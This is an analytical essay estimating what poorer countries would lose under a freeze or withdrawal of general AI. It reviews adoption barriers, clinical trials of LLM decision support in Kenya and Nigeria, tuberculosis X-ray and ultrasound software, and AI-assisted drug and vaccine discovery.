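*AI won't be the next leapfrog miracle*, an essay from the blog Under Development, explains why use might stay shallow. It argues that AI will not repeat the success of mobile phones because it depends on too many other things that poorer countries lack. The title refers to countries that adopted mobile phones without ever building extensive landline networks. Landlines served less than 2% of adults across much of sub-Saharan Africa, but within two decades mobile networks reached about half of the region's adults. In Kenya, the mobile-money service M-Pesa lifted an estimated 194,000 households out of poverty.

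The first obstacle is electricity. About 600 million people in sub-Saharan Africa have none, and many others have an unreliable supply. This seriously hinders a clinic that needs a computer running all day, but it matters less for AI on a phone, because mobile phones spread widely despite the shortage.

For individuals, the lack of devices and connections is a greater obstacle. In sub-Saharan Africa, 13% of people have no mobile broadband coverage, and another 60% have coverage but do not use it. For the poorest fifth, the cheapest internet-enabled device costs about 99% of a month's income. The World Bank's *The AI wave is global. Readiness is not* puts the number of people offline in the region at 900 million, or about 60% of its population. UNDP's *The Next Great Divergence* (2026) reports that about a quarter of people in Asia and the Pacific are offline and that women in South Asia are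 up to 40% less likely than men to own a smartphone.

The essay "Under Development" argues that AI is less accurate in places unlike those its training data came from, and cites several medical tools that failed in African trials. Some of these tools were narrow AI, so the failures also count against the tools that a ban would permit. Local records are often missing too. In a 2024 survey of doctors in Bangladesh, only 5% kept digital patient records.

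Language limits who can use a chatbot well, since most training text is in English. *How Early Adopters Used Generative AI Worldwide* cites a study in which countries whose main languages are common in training data adopted generative AI at about twice the rate of others. Fan and Nguyen also identify not having English as an official language as an obstacle. But this barrier is already getting lower. According to The Star, Microsoft says adoption in some countries, particularly in Asia, is catching up because AI now handles non-European languages better.

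Management matters because advice is useful only to an organisation that can act on it. In a randomised experiment, Indian textile firms that received free, hands-on consulting raised their productivity by 17%, but slowly, and most firms never took up freely available practices on their own. The World Bank notes that factory owners had a similar problem with electricity, because they had to redesign their buildings to get its full benefit. It also reports that 23% of India's formal firms now use AI in some way, against 43% of American firms, and that Indian firms lag further behind in advanced uses. *AI and the Global Productivity Divide* (2025), an OECD paper, adds weak skills and a shortage of finance to these barriers.

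The essay's last premise is that something other than a lack of knowledge often holds people back. Economists call the main obstacle at a given time the binding constraint, because removing any other changes little. Programmes that advise farmers often improve their knowledge, and sometimes their methods, but have inconsistent effects on yields and profits. Many of those farmers cannot get credit to buy fertiliser or have no market for a larger harvest. Similarly, a midwife with an AI-assisted ultrasound scanner can spot a dangerous pregnancy, but the mother still needs access to a surgeon, blood and electricity.

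Usage figures overstate the share of people whom general AI helps, since a farmer who can't get credit may consult a chatbot every day and gain nothing.

### How far the replies succeed

The World Bank mainly proposes delivering AI through the phones people already have. A farmer who cannot read can call a service, ask a question aloud and hear the answer in a local language. The model runs on a remote server, so the caller doesn't need a smartphone or an internet connection. This matters because in low-income countries many more adults own a mobile phone than a smartphone. The approach deals well with the cost of devices and with illiteracy, but it does nothing about shortages of drugs or credit. UNDP also warns against repeating One Laptop per Child, whose computers often sat unused because schools lacked trained teachers, good local content and reliable connections.

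The bank also reports that advanced language models have become considerably cheaper to use, and many are free to download. The price of a model hardly matters to someone who would have to spend a month's income on a device, but it matters much more to a ministry or charity that wants to use a model to answer millions of calls.

A more ambitious reply is that AI will create demand for the other things people need to benefit from it. If a region lacked only electricity to gain a lot from AI, investors would have a strong reason to supply it. *Under Development* answers that people have found electricity useful for 140 years, yet 600 million Africans still lack it. It adds that regions usually lack several things at once, so supplying one brings little return.

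How little it helps to supply one complement depends on whether the same people lack the others too. Suppose that AI needs four complements and that 70% of people have each. If the shortages fall on people independently, 24% have all four (0.7⁴), and supplying one of them to everybody raises that to 34%. If the same 30% lack all four, 70% can already use AI, but supplying one complement helps nobody else. Poor people tend to lack several complements at once, so the second case is probably closer to life in the poorest villages. Investment would bring results sooner in towns, where people may lack only one complement.

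There is some evidence that AI spreads more evenly than the internet did. *Is the education gap in generative AI use smaller than the internet's* (2026) compares the use of generative AI in 16 European countries in 2025 with internet use in the year when it was similarly common. The typical gap between people with high and low education was about half as large for AI. It was 28 percentage points smaller in the main comparison, but only 10 or 11 points smaller in stricter comparisons that covered fewer countries. This is encouraging about whether people with fewer skills would take up AI. But most Europeans with little schooling have electricity and a phone, so the study is little guide to how far poor infrastructure would slow uptake in poorer countries.

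Optimists and sceptics disagree less than their conclusions suggest. The World Bank hopes AI could do a century's work in a decade if governments act swiftly on power, connectivity, skills and institutions. By mid-2026, more than 80 countries had published a national AI strategy, but only one of the 25 low-income countries, Rwanda, had done so.

### Three uptake paths

The three paths below are assumptions, not forecasts or research findings. Each path gives the share of people in poorer countries whom general AI would reach, which is used in the formula for the loss. This equals the share who would use any general AI multiplied by the share of those users who would gain from it in a given field, such as health or farming. On the middle path for 2027, for example, 19% of people would use general AI and 20% of those users would gain from it, so it would reach about 4% of people.

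| Path | 2027 | 2031 | 2036 | 2046 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 18% × 10% = **2%** | 23% × 20% = **5%** | 30% × 30% = **9%** | 44% × 45% = **20%** |
| Middle | 19% × 20% = **4%** | 30% × 40% = **12%** | 44% × 55% = **24%** | 72% × 65% = **47%** |
| High | 22% × 30% = **7%** | 44% × 55% = **24%** | 72% × 70% = **50%** | 90% × 80% = **72%** |

All three start from Microsoft's estimate of 16.2% for the Global South in mid-2026. That grouping usually includes a few rich countries, such as Singapore, but their populations are too small to change the average much. The share of users who gain is a guess throughout. It starts low because much current use is for coursework and programming, and it rises as services improve and complements become available.

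On the low path, use grows at half its recent pace. This would happen if the people easiest to reach already have AI, and if power, handsets and trained staff remain as scarce as *Under Development* predicts. The result for 2046 matches the one-fifth from extending Comin and Mestieri's trend.

The middle path assumes that growth continues at its recent rate of 2.8 points a year. Voice services and better language coverage would bring in new users, while clinics, schools and farms would take years to reorganise around the technology. By 2046, nearly half of those who could benefit would do so, close to the average depth of use that Comin and Mestieri found for past technologies.

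The high path assumes that uptake continues at twice the recent pace until 90% of people use general AI. This requires that governments meet most of the World Bank's conditions and that phone services reach people without smartphones. Half of potential beneficiaries would gain by 2036, 14 years after the launch of ChatGPT. That is very fast, since mobile phones took up to two decades to reach half of adults in sub-Saharan Africa, although AI can use networks that mobile companies have already built.

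The paths are averages for all poorer countries. Low-income countries would start well below them, and even the low path may be too high for those countries in the first years. In health and schooling, AI could help more people than use it, because one nurse or teacher with a good tool serves many people. The paths do not apply to medicines that AI helps invent, since patients can take them without using AI.

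## Diagnosis and treatment in clinics

In poorer countries, 60% of deaths from treatable conditions are among people who had already reached the health system, as Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues note in *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* (2026). Poor care therefore kills more people in these countries than lack of care. An AI tool that helped health workers choose the right test or drug could prevent some of these deaths without new clinics or doctors.

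Researchers have tested both general and narrow AI in routine care and have found clearer improvements in health workers' practice than in patients' outcomes.

### A trial of general AI in Kenya

The strongest evidence on general AI comes from a randomised trial that Agweyu and colleagues ran at 16 clinics in and around Nairobi. The clinics belong to Penda Health, a private social enterprise. Patients there usually see a clinical officer, who has a three-year diploma instead of a medical degree. During the visit, a tool called AI Consult sends the officer's notes, without the patient's name, to OpenAI's GPT-4o model. The officer then sees a green light if the model detects no problem, yellow for a minor concern or red for a serious one, along with advice. Officers can ignore the advice.

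The researchers randomly assigned 52 of the 103 officers to get the tool. Between April and July 2025, they enrolled 9,691 patients and phoned them three days and 14 days after their visits. Family doctors who did not know which patients had seen an AI-assisted officer then judged whether treatment had failed. Treatment counted as a failure if the patient came back with unresolved symptoms, needed unplanned care at a higher level, or suffered a safety problem such as a missed diagnosis or a wrong prescription.

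Treatment failed for 102 of 4,693 patients (2.2%) whose officers had the tool and for 94 of 4,654 (2.0%) whose officers did not. After adjusting for differences between clinics and between officers, the estimated odds of failure (failures divided by successes) were 23% lower with the tool, an odds ratio of 0.77 with a 95% confidence interval from 0.55 to 1.08. The interval includes 1, which would mean no effect, so the trial did not establish that AI Consult makes patients better off, although its results make a large harm unlikely.

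The researchers designed the trial to detect a fall in failures from 2% to 1%, so it was too small to detect a modest benefit reliably. It was much too small to measure an effect on deaths, since only 14 patients in the AI group and 17 in the other group died or went to hospital. The University of Birmingham's *AI clinical support tool improved clinician decisions in real-world primary care trial* reports that detecting modest effects on such outcomes could take more than 100,000 patients.

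### Why the raw and adjusted results disagree

Failures were slightly more common with the tool in the raw figures but less common in the adjusted estimate, probably because the two groups' patients were distributed differently across clinics. At the Zimmerman clinic, officers with the tool saw 1,088 of the trial's patients and officers without it saw 401. At the Pipeline clinic, the numbers were 90 and 585. If failures are more common at clinics like Zimmerman, perhaps because patients arrive sicker, the group with the tool could have more failures overall even if the tool reduces them at every clinic.

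The invented figures below show how this can happen.

| | Failures with the tool | Failures without the tool |
|---|---|---|
| Clinic A | 30 of 1,000 (3.0%) | 20 of 500 (4.0%) |
| Clinic B | 4 of 500 (0.8%) | 10 of 1,000 (1.0%) |
| Both clinics | 34 of 1,500 (2.3%) | 30 of 1,500 (2.0%) |

The tool reduces failures at both clinics, but the combined failure rate is higher with it because two-thirds of the patients treated with it attend the riskier clinic. Statisticians call this reversal Simpson's paradox. The adjusted analysis largely avoids it by giving each clinic and each officer a separate underlying failure rate, so it relies mainly on comparisons within clinics.

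For this reason the adjusted figure is the better guide, but it depends on a statistical model based on only 196 failures. When Agweyu and colleagues also adjusted for patients' age, sex and diagnosis and for officers' experience, the odds ratio was 0.72, with an interval from 0.50 to 1.03. Their estimates for individual clinics favoured the tool at 14 of the 16, but this is weaker support than it seems because their method pulls each clinic's estimate towards the overall average.

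### Better notes and the same patients

AI Consult had a much clearer effect on officers' notes. Experts reviewed the notes from 2,000 visits in the trial. With the tool, the odds that they judged the diagnosis appropriate were 74% higher, and the odds that they judged the treatment plan appropriate were 71% higher.

The experts also examined 1,000 cases in which the model had raised a red alert. They rated its advice as mostly or definitely safe and appropriate in 92% of them, and as unsafe or inappropriate to some degree in 4%. Officers followed the advice fully in only 20% of cases, partly in 57% and not at all in 23%. The experts considered the officer's response to the advice unjustified in 72% of cases. Patients may therefore have missed much of the potential benefit because officers often did not fully follow the advice.

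*AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025), an earlier study of the same tool, had more encouraging results. It compared nearly 40,000 visits at 15 Penda clinics, where clinicians were again randomly assigned to work with or without AI Consult. A panel of 108 doctors read the notes from 5,666 of the visits without knowing whether the clinician had the tool. The doctors found 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors in the AI group. OpenAI funded this study and some of its employees helped write it, whereas the Gates Foundation funded the later trial and OpenAI had no part in its design or analysis.

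Both sets of results can be right, because errors are common in these clinics and treatment failures are rare. The figures in the earlier study imply that reviewers found a treatment error in about 57% of visits without the tool and 49% with it. In the later trial, treatment failed for about 2% of patients. Most people who visit a primary care clinic have an illness that passes within two weeks, even if the officer chooses the wrong drug. Korom and colleagues also asked patients how they felt eight days after the visit. In the AI group, 3.8% were no better, compared with 4.3% in the other group, a difference that could be due to chance.

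If 13% fewer treatment errors led to 13% fewer treatment failures, about three more patients in every 1,000 would avoid one. The trial's results allow for an effect of that size.

Coaching may explain some of the remaining difference. During the main part of the earlier study, Penda's managers tracked how often each clinician left a red alert unresolved, told clinicians how they compared with colleagues, and sent experienced users to coach them. In the month before this effort began, the reductions in diagnostic and treatment errors were only 6% and 4%, and both could have been due to chance. The later trial added no incentives to use the tool.

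Reviewers who see only the notes may also overestimate how much care has improved, since a tool can improve the notes more than the care. *Does LLM Assistance Improve Healthcare Delivery* (Abaluck, Pless and colleagues, 2026) tested this at two clinics in Kano, Nigeria. Community health workers examined 660 patients, wrote a care plan for each, read a language model's comments and revised the plan. A doctor at the clinic then examined and treated the same patient, and afterwards rated the original and revised plans without being told which was which.

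After getting the model's advice, the health workers changed their prescriptions for 54% of patients, and they reported after 95% of visits that the model had helped them provide better care. But the doctors who had examined the patients saw little improvement. They found errors in 64% of the original plans, and the model's help reduced that share by about one percentage point, a difference that could be due to chance. The share of plans that lacked a needed medicine fell from 38% to about 36%.

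Academic doctors then read the notes of 59 of these patients, whom the researchers had chosen mainly because the clinic doctors' ratings were extreme. The academic doctors found that the model's help reduced the share of plans with errors by 16 percentage points. In the clinic doctors' ratings of the same patients, the share fell by only four points, which could again have been due to chance.

Much of the disagreement was about patients with uncontrolled high blood pressure. The academic doctors thought the extra treatment the model suggested had a large benefit. The clinic doctors may have underestimated the long-term danger, or they may have known from talking to the patients that the treatment was unlikely to work. So the reviews of notes may be right, but they cannot show that patients benefited.

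Laboratory results did not show that the model identified more patients who were sick. Its advice led health workers to add 42 tests for anaemia and urinary infections, of which two were positive, and to drop 31 malaria tests, of which 30 would have been negative and one positive.

### What it costs to prevent a failure

GPT-4o cost an average of $0.04 per patient in the Kenyan trial, or $40 per 1,000 patients. The trial's central estimate was five fewer treatment failures per 1,000 patients, so each failure prevented would cost $8 in model fees. This figure is a weak estimate because the number of failures prevented is uncertain.

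| Effect per 1,000 patients | Model fees | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 13 fewer failures | $40 | About $3 per failure prevented |
| 5 fewer failures (central estimate) | $40 | $8 per failure prevented |
| No change | $40 | Nothing gained |
| 1 more failure | $40 | Patients worse off |

Penda handles about 400,000 visits a year. If the tool had the same effect on all of them, it would prevent about 2,000 failures a year on the central estimate, with an interval from 5,200 fewer failures to 400 more.

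Model fees are only part of the cost. Penda had used electronic records since 2017 and had a team that could design, test and monitor the tool. A public clinic that keeps its records on paper would first have to pay for computers, an internet connection and training. Patients in the AI group received antibiotics that cost $0.15 less on average, with an interval from $0.04 to $0.25. This saving would more than cover the model fees, but the researchers made the comparison only after seeing the trial's main results, so it needs confirmation.

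Preventing treatment failures cheaply is not necessarily a cheap way to improve health. At least 165 of the 196 patients whose treatment failed neither died nor went to hospital. If the average failure took away four days of healthy life, which is purely an assumption, preventing five failures per 1,000 patients would avert about 0.05 DALYs, at roughly $730 per DALY.

The Nigerian study's estimate is much larger. Abaluck and colleagues asked the clinic doctors how much healthy life each patient would have lost if the health worker's plan had replaced the doctor's own. On average, the model's help reduced this loss by about 147 hours, or six days. That would be about 17 DALYs per 1,000 patients, some 300 times the Kenyan illustration. The statistical uncertainty is very wide, from about 35 days gained to 23 days lost per patient, and the figures are doctors' judgements, not measured health.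 The comparison still shows how much such estimates depend on what researchers count. The Nigerian doctors considered disability and death years later, while the Kenyan researchers stopped counting after 14 days. Count only the first two weeks, and a tool that got more people treated for high blood pressure might show no benefit, even if it prevented strokes in the 2030s. In the Kenyan trial, though, officers with the tool were no more likely to diagnose high blood pressure or start treating it.

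All of these estimates come from private urban clinics. Penda regularly audits its officers' work, so the tool may have had fewer mistakes to correct there than it would in an ordinary public clinic. But in a rural clinic with no drugs or laboratory, officers couldn't act on much of the advice.

### Advice for village health workers and patients

Where no clinical officer is available, general AI could advise a village health worker or the patient directly. This use has been tested less directly, on the quality of answers rather than on patients' health. Rutunda, Williams and colleagues (2026), in *Large language models for frontline healthcare support in low-resource settings*, collected 5,609 questions from 101 community health workers in Rwanda. Evaluators compared answers from five language models with those from local clinicians on a sample of 524 question-and-answer pairs. All five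 models scored higher than the clinicians. The best two averaged about 4.5 out of 5, and one of them, Gemini-2, outscored local general practitioners by an average of 0.83 points. The models scored slightly lower in Kinyarwanda, but still above the clinicians. Each of their answers also cost less than a five-hundredth as much as a clinician's.

These results show that models can supply the necessary knowledge, at least in answer to written questions, but not that a health worker would ask the right question or describe a sick child accurately. In Nigeria, Abaluck and colleagues tested how much the description matters by giving the model the doctor's account of the patient instead of the health worker's. The model's advice on tests moved closer to the doctor's decisions, but the model still made more than one recommendation per patient that would have moved the plan further from the doctor's.

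The PROMPTS trial in Kenya found gains in mothers' knowledge and use of care. A trial in China tested a primary care chatbot called P&P Care on 2,113 people in 11 provinces. *A community-codesigned LLM-powered chatbot for primary care* (2026) reports that people who took short online lessons before a consultation scored 2.95 on a measure of health awareness, against 2.34 for people who had only the consultation. Because both groups used the chatbot, the difference measures the effect of the lessons and cannot be used to estimate what people would lose if the chatbot were withdrawn.

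Direct advice could still do more good than help for clinical officers, because it can reach people who would otherwise get no advice. Researchers cannot convert knowledge and clinic visits into DALYs without assuming how often they lead to effective treatment.

### Reading chest X-rays for tuberculosis

Tuberculosis is a good case for narrow AI because one in four people with the active disease goes undiagnosed or unreported, and many places have no radiologist to read X-rays. Software can give each X-ray a score instead, and people who score above a chosen threshold provide sputum for a genetic test that can confirm the disease. The test is expensive, so the software saves money if it rules out many healthy people without missing many sick ones. The World Health Organization has recommended this use since 2021.

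Sensitivity is the share of people with tuberculosis whom the software flags, and specificity is the share of people without the disease whom it clears. Raising the threshold for flagging someone increases specificity and lowers sensitivity. In *A multi-country head-to-head accuracy comparison*, Worodria, Castro and colleagues (2026) tested seven products on X-rays from 3,901 adults with a long-lasting cough in seven countries. With each product set to catch 90% of cases, specificity ranged from 30.9% to 73.5%. Only CAD4TB, qXR and INSIGHT CXR reached the 70% target.

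The gap between products greatly affects a clinic's budget. Suppose 50 of 1,000 coughing patients have tuberculosis. Any of the products would flag 45 of them at that setting. The best would also send about 250 people without the disease for the sputum test, and the worst about 660.

Accuracy also varied between countries and groups of patients. Setting a separate threshold for each population reduced the differences, except for people with HIV, people aged 50 or over and people who had previously had tuberculosis. In southern Africa, where HIV and past tuberculosis are common, these groups include many of the people a screening programme most needs to reach.

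Even a change of X-ray machine can alter the software's scores. In *Community-based tuberculosis screening with computer-aided detection technology*, Reither, Vanobberghen and colleagues (2026) used CAD4TB to screen 20,023 adults in Lesotho and South Africa. The scores depended so heavily on the equipment that the researchers had to reset their thresholds early in the trial. The software still flagged 30% of people in Lesotho for a sputum test and only 9% in South Africa. A health ministry therefore can't install the software with the maker's settings and expect the published accuracy.

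In the study, a cheap blood test for inflammation could not reduce the number of sputum tests. In the main comparison, X-ray software alone found 69 of 73 cases at $5,454 per case, while software plus the blood test found 60 at $7,486 per case. Of the people with confirmed tuberculosis, 46% had none of the main symptoms, so testing only people with a cough or fever would have missed many of them.

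Everyone in the trial had an AI-read X-ray, so the trial cannot directly show what the software adds. The closest evidence is a calculation that giving everyone the sputum test and no X-ray would cost an estimated $6,961 per case found. The software therefore appears to cut the cost of finding each case by about a fifth, although the uncertainty ranges overlap and giving everyone the sputum test would find more cases.

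In *Computer-aided X-ray screening for tuberculosis and HIV testing among adults with cough*, MacPherson, Webb and colleagues (2021) randomly assigned 1,462 adults at a clinic in Blantyre, Malawi, to ordinary care, HIV testing, or HIV testing plus an X-ray read by an older version of the CAD4TB software.

| | Ordinary care | HIV testing | HIV testing and AI-read X-ray |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patients | 473 | 492 | 497 |
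| Started tuberculosis treatment within 56 days | 5 (1.1%) | 8 (1.6%) | 15 (3.0%) |
| Median days until treatment | 11 | 6 | 1 |
| Extra cost per patient | – | $3.58 | $19.92 |
| Probability of being cost-effective | – | 83.9% | 0% |

Patients who had the X-ray started treatment at 2.9 times the rate of patients in ordinary care (interval 1.04 to 7.87). The fairest test of the X-ray itself is a comparison with HIV testing alone, where the difference was only seven patients and could be due to chance.

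The last row of the table gives the probability that each programme cost less than $1,200 per quality-adjusted life year (QALY), a year in full health. The 0% is partly due to the short follow-up of 56 days, in which nobody can gain more than 0.15 of a QALY. By simple division, the X-ray cost about $1,200 for each additional person who started treatment. Untreated tuberculosis often kills, and if treatment gave each of those people just two more years of healthy life, the cost would be about $600 per year gained. That calculation rests on seven patients and assumes that they would otherwise have stayed untreated, so it shows only that the software could be good value over a lifetime.

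As with AI Consult, researchers have measured how X-ray software affects the care people receive far better than how it affects their health. But more people starting tuberculosis treatment is a more convincing sign of future health than better notes, because the treatment is known to cure the disease. In Lesotho and South Africa, 70 of 78 people with confirmed tuberculosis were on treatment 56 days after enrolment.

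### Ultrasound in pregnancy

The World Health Organization recommends at least one ultrasound scan before the 24th week of pregnancy. Many rural clinics lack a working scanner or anyone trained to use one, according to *Artificial Intelligence-Assisted Fetal Ultrasound in Low-Resource Settings*, a 2026 review. Narrow AI can help with the lack of training by guiding a midwife as she moves the probe, then estimating the age of the fetus or detecting that it is lying in the wrong position.

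*Using artificial intelligence as a technological tool in gynecologic and obstetric health*, another review, summarises two accuracy studies from 2022 in which the software worked on low-cost scanners without an internet connection and gave usable results when people with minimal training held the probe. Accuracy studies can show that a tool produces the right answer, but they do not measure whether more mothers and babies survive, which also depends on whether a hospital can act on the result.

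### The loss under each kind of ban

The table sets out what people would lose if each tool were already in use when the ban began.

| Tool | Best evidence of benefit | Loss under a freeze | Loss under a withdrawal |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Consult (general) | 5 fewer failures per 1,000 patients, with an interval from 13 fewer to 1 more | None at first, then whatever newer models would have added | The whole benefit, except what simpler reminders could replace |
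| Second opinions for health workers in Nigeria (general) | Little or no improvement, according to doctors who saw the patients | None at first, then possibly large if newer models gave much better advice | Little on present evidence |
| Chatbots for village health workers and patients (general) | Better written answers, more knowledge and more visits to clinics | None at first, then whatever newer models would have added | The whole benefit, which nobody has measured in DALYs |
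| Tuberculosis X-ray software (narrow) | Faster treatment and probably more people treated | None directly | None directly |
| AI-guided ultrasound (narrow) | Accurate scans by people with little training | None directly | None directly |

In its first few years, a freeze would probably do little harm to AI Consult, because model quality does not seem to be the main obstacle. Penda has already achieved more with GPT-4o by changing how officers use it. In the first version of the tool, officers had to click a button to ask for advice. Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues (2026), in *Safety of a large language model-based clinical decision support system*, reviewed 1,469 visits from 2024 in which they did so. Officers left their notes unchanged in 62% of them. The model gave potentially harmful advice in 7.8% of the visits, and more than half of that advice appeared at least partly in the final notes.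 Penda then made the tool run automatically and, during the 2025 study, coached its officers. The share of visits that ended with an unresolved red alert fell from 35–40% to 20%. Other clinics could still make the same improvements under a freeze.

Penda could also replace GPT-4o with a better existing model, since Korom and colleagues designed AI Consult to work with any general model. If OpenAI stopped offering its models, the clinics could switch to an open-weight one such as DeepSeek-R1, one of the models that outscored Rwandan clinicians.

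The Nigerian results are a reason to expect a larger loss from a long freeze. 35% of the model's recommendations would have moved the health worker's plan further from the doctor's, and health workers were only slightly better than chance at telling good advice from bad. People with so little training need a model that is right more often, or one that can question and examine the patient itself. No trial has measured how much such a model would help.

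If general AI were withdrawn, Penda could fall back on simpler software. In 2019 and 2020, it built rule-based reminders into its record system. Within a year, adherence to treatment guidelines rose from the national level of 40% to more than 90%, helped by other efforts to improve quality. The rules covered only some common conditions, and officers still made many mistakes in history-taking, diagnosis and treatment. If officers without AI Consult still saw these reminders during the trial, the trial's estimate of five fewer failures already excludes the reminders' benefit. If some of those officers also consulted chatbots on their own phones, the trial would understate the loss, because a withdrawal would remove those chatbots too.

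The table lists no direct loss for X-ray and ultrasound software because both kinds of ban would permit it. This assumes the software would remain at least as good as general AI at the same task. Future general models might be able to read X-rays from any machine without new thresholds being set for each one, or consider an X-ray together with the patient's history of tuberculosis and HIV. If so, poorer countries would lose that improvement under a ban, even though they would keep all their current tools.

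## New medicines and vaccines

A correct diagnosis helps only if an effective treatment exists. General AI could also help scientists invent treatments and vaccines. This may be the largest health gain poorer countries would lose under a ban, but it is also the least certain. Tuberculosis killed about 1.13 million people in 2025 (Shetty, 2026, *Global Tuberculosis Burden Declining, But Five Years Behind Schedule*), and malaria killed 610,000 in 2024 (Danielou, *World Malaria Report 2025*).

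### Amodei's forecast

The best-known forecast comes from *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024), by Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic. Amodei guesses that "powerful AI" could achieve 50 to 100 years of progress in biology within five to ten years of being built. Amodei defines powerful AI as a model that surpasses Nobel Prize winners in most fields, works alone for days or weeks, directs laboratory equipment and runs as millions of copies. It would plan and run research as a biologist does, as well as analyse data.

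Amodei reasons that a few discoveries, roughly one a year, drive more than half of the progress in biology. Examples include the gene-editing method CRISPR and mRNA vaccines. These discoveries seem to depend on talent more than on money or luck, because the same few researchers make them repeatedly and they often could have been made sooner. Biologists knew about CRISPR in bacteria in the 1980s, for example, but took another 25 years to realize they could edit genes with it. Many discoveries also don't depend on one another, so AI could pursue them at the same time. If powerful AI made them ten times as often, it would produce 50 to 100 years' worth in five to ten years.

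The discoveries must then become medicines quickly. Amodei argues that trials are slow largely because most new drugs barely work, so researchers need very large studies to detect a benefit. The mRNA vaccines against Covid worked so well that regulators approved them in nine months, and Amodei assumes a drug would take about a year. He predicts reliable prevention and treatment of nearly all natural infectious diseases, though germs that quickly evolve drug resistance could be an exception.

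Amodei also guesses that about half of the health benefits could reach even the poorest countries within five to ten years. Health workers have wiped out smallpox and nearly wiped out polio, and AI could plan such campaigns better. Some new products would be easy to deliver, such as a malaria vaccine that works after one dose. Amodei stresses that success would take a huge effort by donors and governments. He is less confident about incomes, and the essay describes growth of 20% a year as a "dream scenario".

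All of this is an expert's guess, as Amodei acknowledges, and his company sells general AI. The part about delivery is the weakest. Its five to ten years start at the same time as the five to ten years for research, which leaves almost no time for medicines to spread from rich countries to poor ones. The Covid vaccines are also an unusually favourable precedent. Governments ordered them before the trials ended, and the virus was so common that the trials produced results within months, advantages that few diseases of the poor offer.

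### From a target to a patient

Research on a drug usually starts with a target, a molecule in the microbe or the patient that the drug could act on. A vaccine needs an antigen, a piece of the microbe that the immune system can learn to recognise. According to Devex's *3 ways AI can support drug innovation and global research equity*, a promising compound can take up to 20 years to reach patients as a medicine.

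| Step | What narrow AI does now | What general agents do now | What neither speeds up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finding a target | Predicts protein shapes and ranks a microbe's proteins | Search the literature and suggest targets | Growing microbes to confirm the target |
| Designing a molecule or antigen | Generates and scores millions of candidates | Choose and run the design software | Making the compounds |
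| Laboratory tests | Predicts toxicity and absorption | Write protocols and direct robots | The pace of living cells and animals |
| Trials | Helps read scans and test results | Draft plans and reports | Waiting for people to recover, relapse or fall ill |
| Approval | Little | Draft and check applications | Collecting long-term safety data |
| Manufacture | Spots faults in production | Help write procedures and records | Building factories and testing batches |
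| Purchase | Forecasts demand | Explain forecasts to health officials | Finding the money |
| Delivery | Predicts where stocks will run out | Help plan staffing and supplies | Training staff, keeping vaccines cold and winning trust |

A recent tuberculosis project shows why confirming a drug's target takes time. Zhu (2026), in *抗结核新药研发获重要进展*, describes how researchers in Guangzhou modified an allergy drug to make DL25, a compound that stops tuberculosis bacteria from growing. To learn how it works, they bred resistant bacteria and sequenced their genomes. Every mutation was in the gene for one enzyme, which the bacteria need and humans lack. The team plans to use AI to improve the compound. An AI model might have suggested the enzyme sooner, but the researchers would still have had to grow the bacteria, which divide only about once a day.

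Narrow AI has advanced furthest in drug design. MIT News' *Using generative AI, researchers design compounds that can kill drug-resistant bacteria* describes new antibiotics for gonorrhoea and for MRSA, a staphylococcus that resists many common drugs. A review, *Artificial Intelligence-Integrated Proteome-Wide Target Prioritization for Drug Discovery against Multidrug-Resistant Neisseria gonorrhoeae*, reports that the researchers screened more than 45 million compounds and generated over 36 million new ones by computer. They tested 24 in the laboratory, and seven attacked bacteria without harming human cells. The best two, NG1 and DN1, reduced infections in mice.

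Design software can also waste chemists' time. *Harnessing artificial intelligence for antimicrobial discovery and optimization* warns that unconstrained models propose molecules that are impractical or impossible to make. *SyntheMol-RL* describes a model that avoids much of this problem by searching 46 billion compounds that chemists should be able to make easily. Researchers made 79 of the compounds it suggested. Thirteen were potent against staphylococcus in the laboratory, and one worked on infected wounds in mice.

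Medicines for Malaria Venture (MMV), a non-profit, offers a free model that predicts whether a compound will act against the malaria parasite. MMV's head of drug discovery, Jeremy Burrows, told Sassmannshausen (2025, *Can AI Democratize the Global Fight Against Malaria?*) that the model makes tested compounds ten times as likely to work. In March 2026, MMV and the London company deepmirror launched dd4gh, which also designs compounds. It narrows thousands of options to about 20 for chemists to make and test, then learns from the results and proposes the next batch. Burrows says the long wait for chemical ingredients is a major obstacle for African laboratories. The developers therefore planned to have dd4gh favour compounds whose ingredients are available locally, which would shorten the wait but not eliminate it.

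General agents can run this kind of software without a specialist at each step. *El Agente Fármaco* (2026) describes an agent whose test cases include an enzyme from *Klebsiella pneumoniae*, a common cause of drug-resistant hospital infections, and AmpC, an enzyme that bacteria use to destroy antibiotics. The researchers compared the agent's choices with those of human experts for a different target, but the comparison used simulated binding and molecular properties, which do not show whether a compound works in a patient.

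*AI Agents in Drug Discovery* (2025) reports that agents have shortened some workflows from months to hours. Companies already use them widely. *Agents in the Wild* (2026) notes that the vaccine maker Moderna reports more than 750 agent-based applications in its research and development. Saving six months of analysis gets a medicine or vaccine to patients six months sooner only if the analysis was holding the project up. If the team was waiting for ingredients or mice, the time saved overall may be close to zero.

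### Trials and what follows them

Amodei is right that better products allow faster trials. A hypothetical tuberculosis vaccine trial might enroll 20,000 people and vaccinate half of them, in a place where 0.5% of unvaccinated people develop the disease each year. After three months, researchers would expect 12 or 13 cases in the unvaccinated group. If the vaccine prevented 90% of cases, they would expect about one case in the vaccinated group, which would be convincing evidence that it works. If it prevented half, they would expect about six, and the difference could easily be due to chance. But no number of AI agents could make the cases appear sooner, and researchers cannot tell from three months of data whether protection lasts for years.

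The first malaria vaccine, RTS,S, took far longer to pass through these steps. The drug company GSK created it in 1987. Its final-stage trial ran from 2009 to 2014, European regulators backed it in 2015, and Ghana, Kenya and Malawi started pilot programmes in 2019. The World Health Organization (WHO) first recommended it in 2021, according to allAfrica (2026). A faster discovery would not have shortened the 12 years between the start of the last trial and the recommendation. A second malaria vaccine, R21, took about two years to pass through the same steps, from 2021 to 2023. Officials and funders can evidently move much faster, with or without AI, when an earlier product has already been through the process.

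After a medicine or vaccine is approved, the main constraint is often money. Shetty reports that spending on preventing, diagnosing and treating tuberculosis was $6.6 billion in 2025, or 30% of the annual target for 2027. The disease is already curable, yet more than a million people still die of it each year. Timely treatment has saved about 86 million lives since 2000, according to Wang (2026), in *世卫：2025年全球结核病发病和死亡人数继续下降*. Smith (2026), in *WHO report*, identifies costs to patients and their households as a major barrier to diagnosis and treatment. A better drug would not reach people who cannot afford a diagnosis, although a vaccine might protect some of them.

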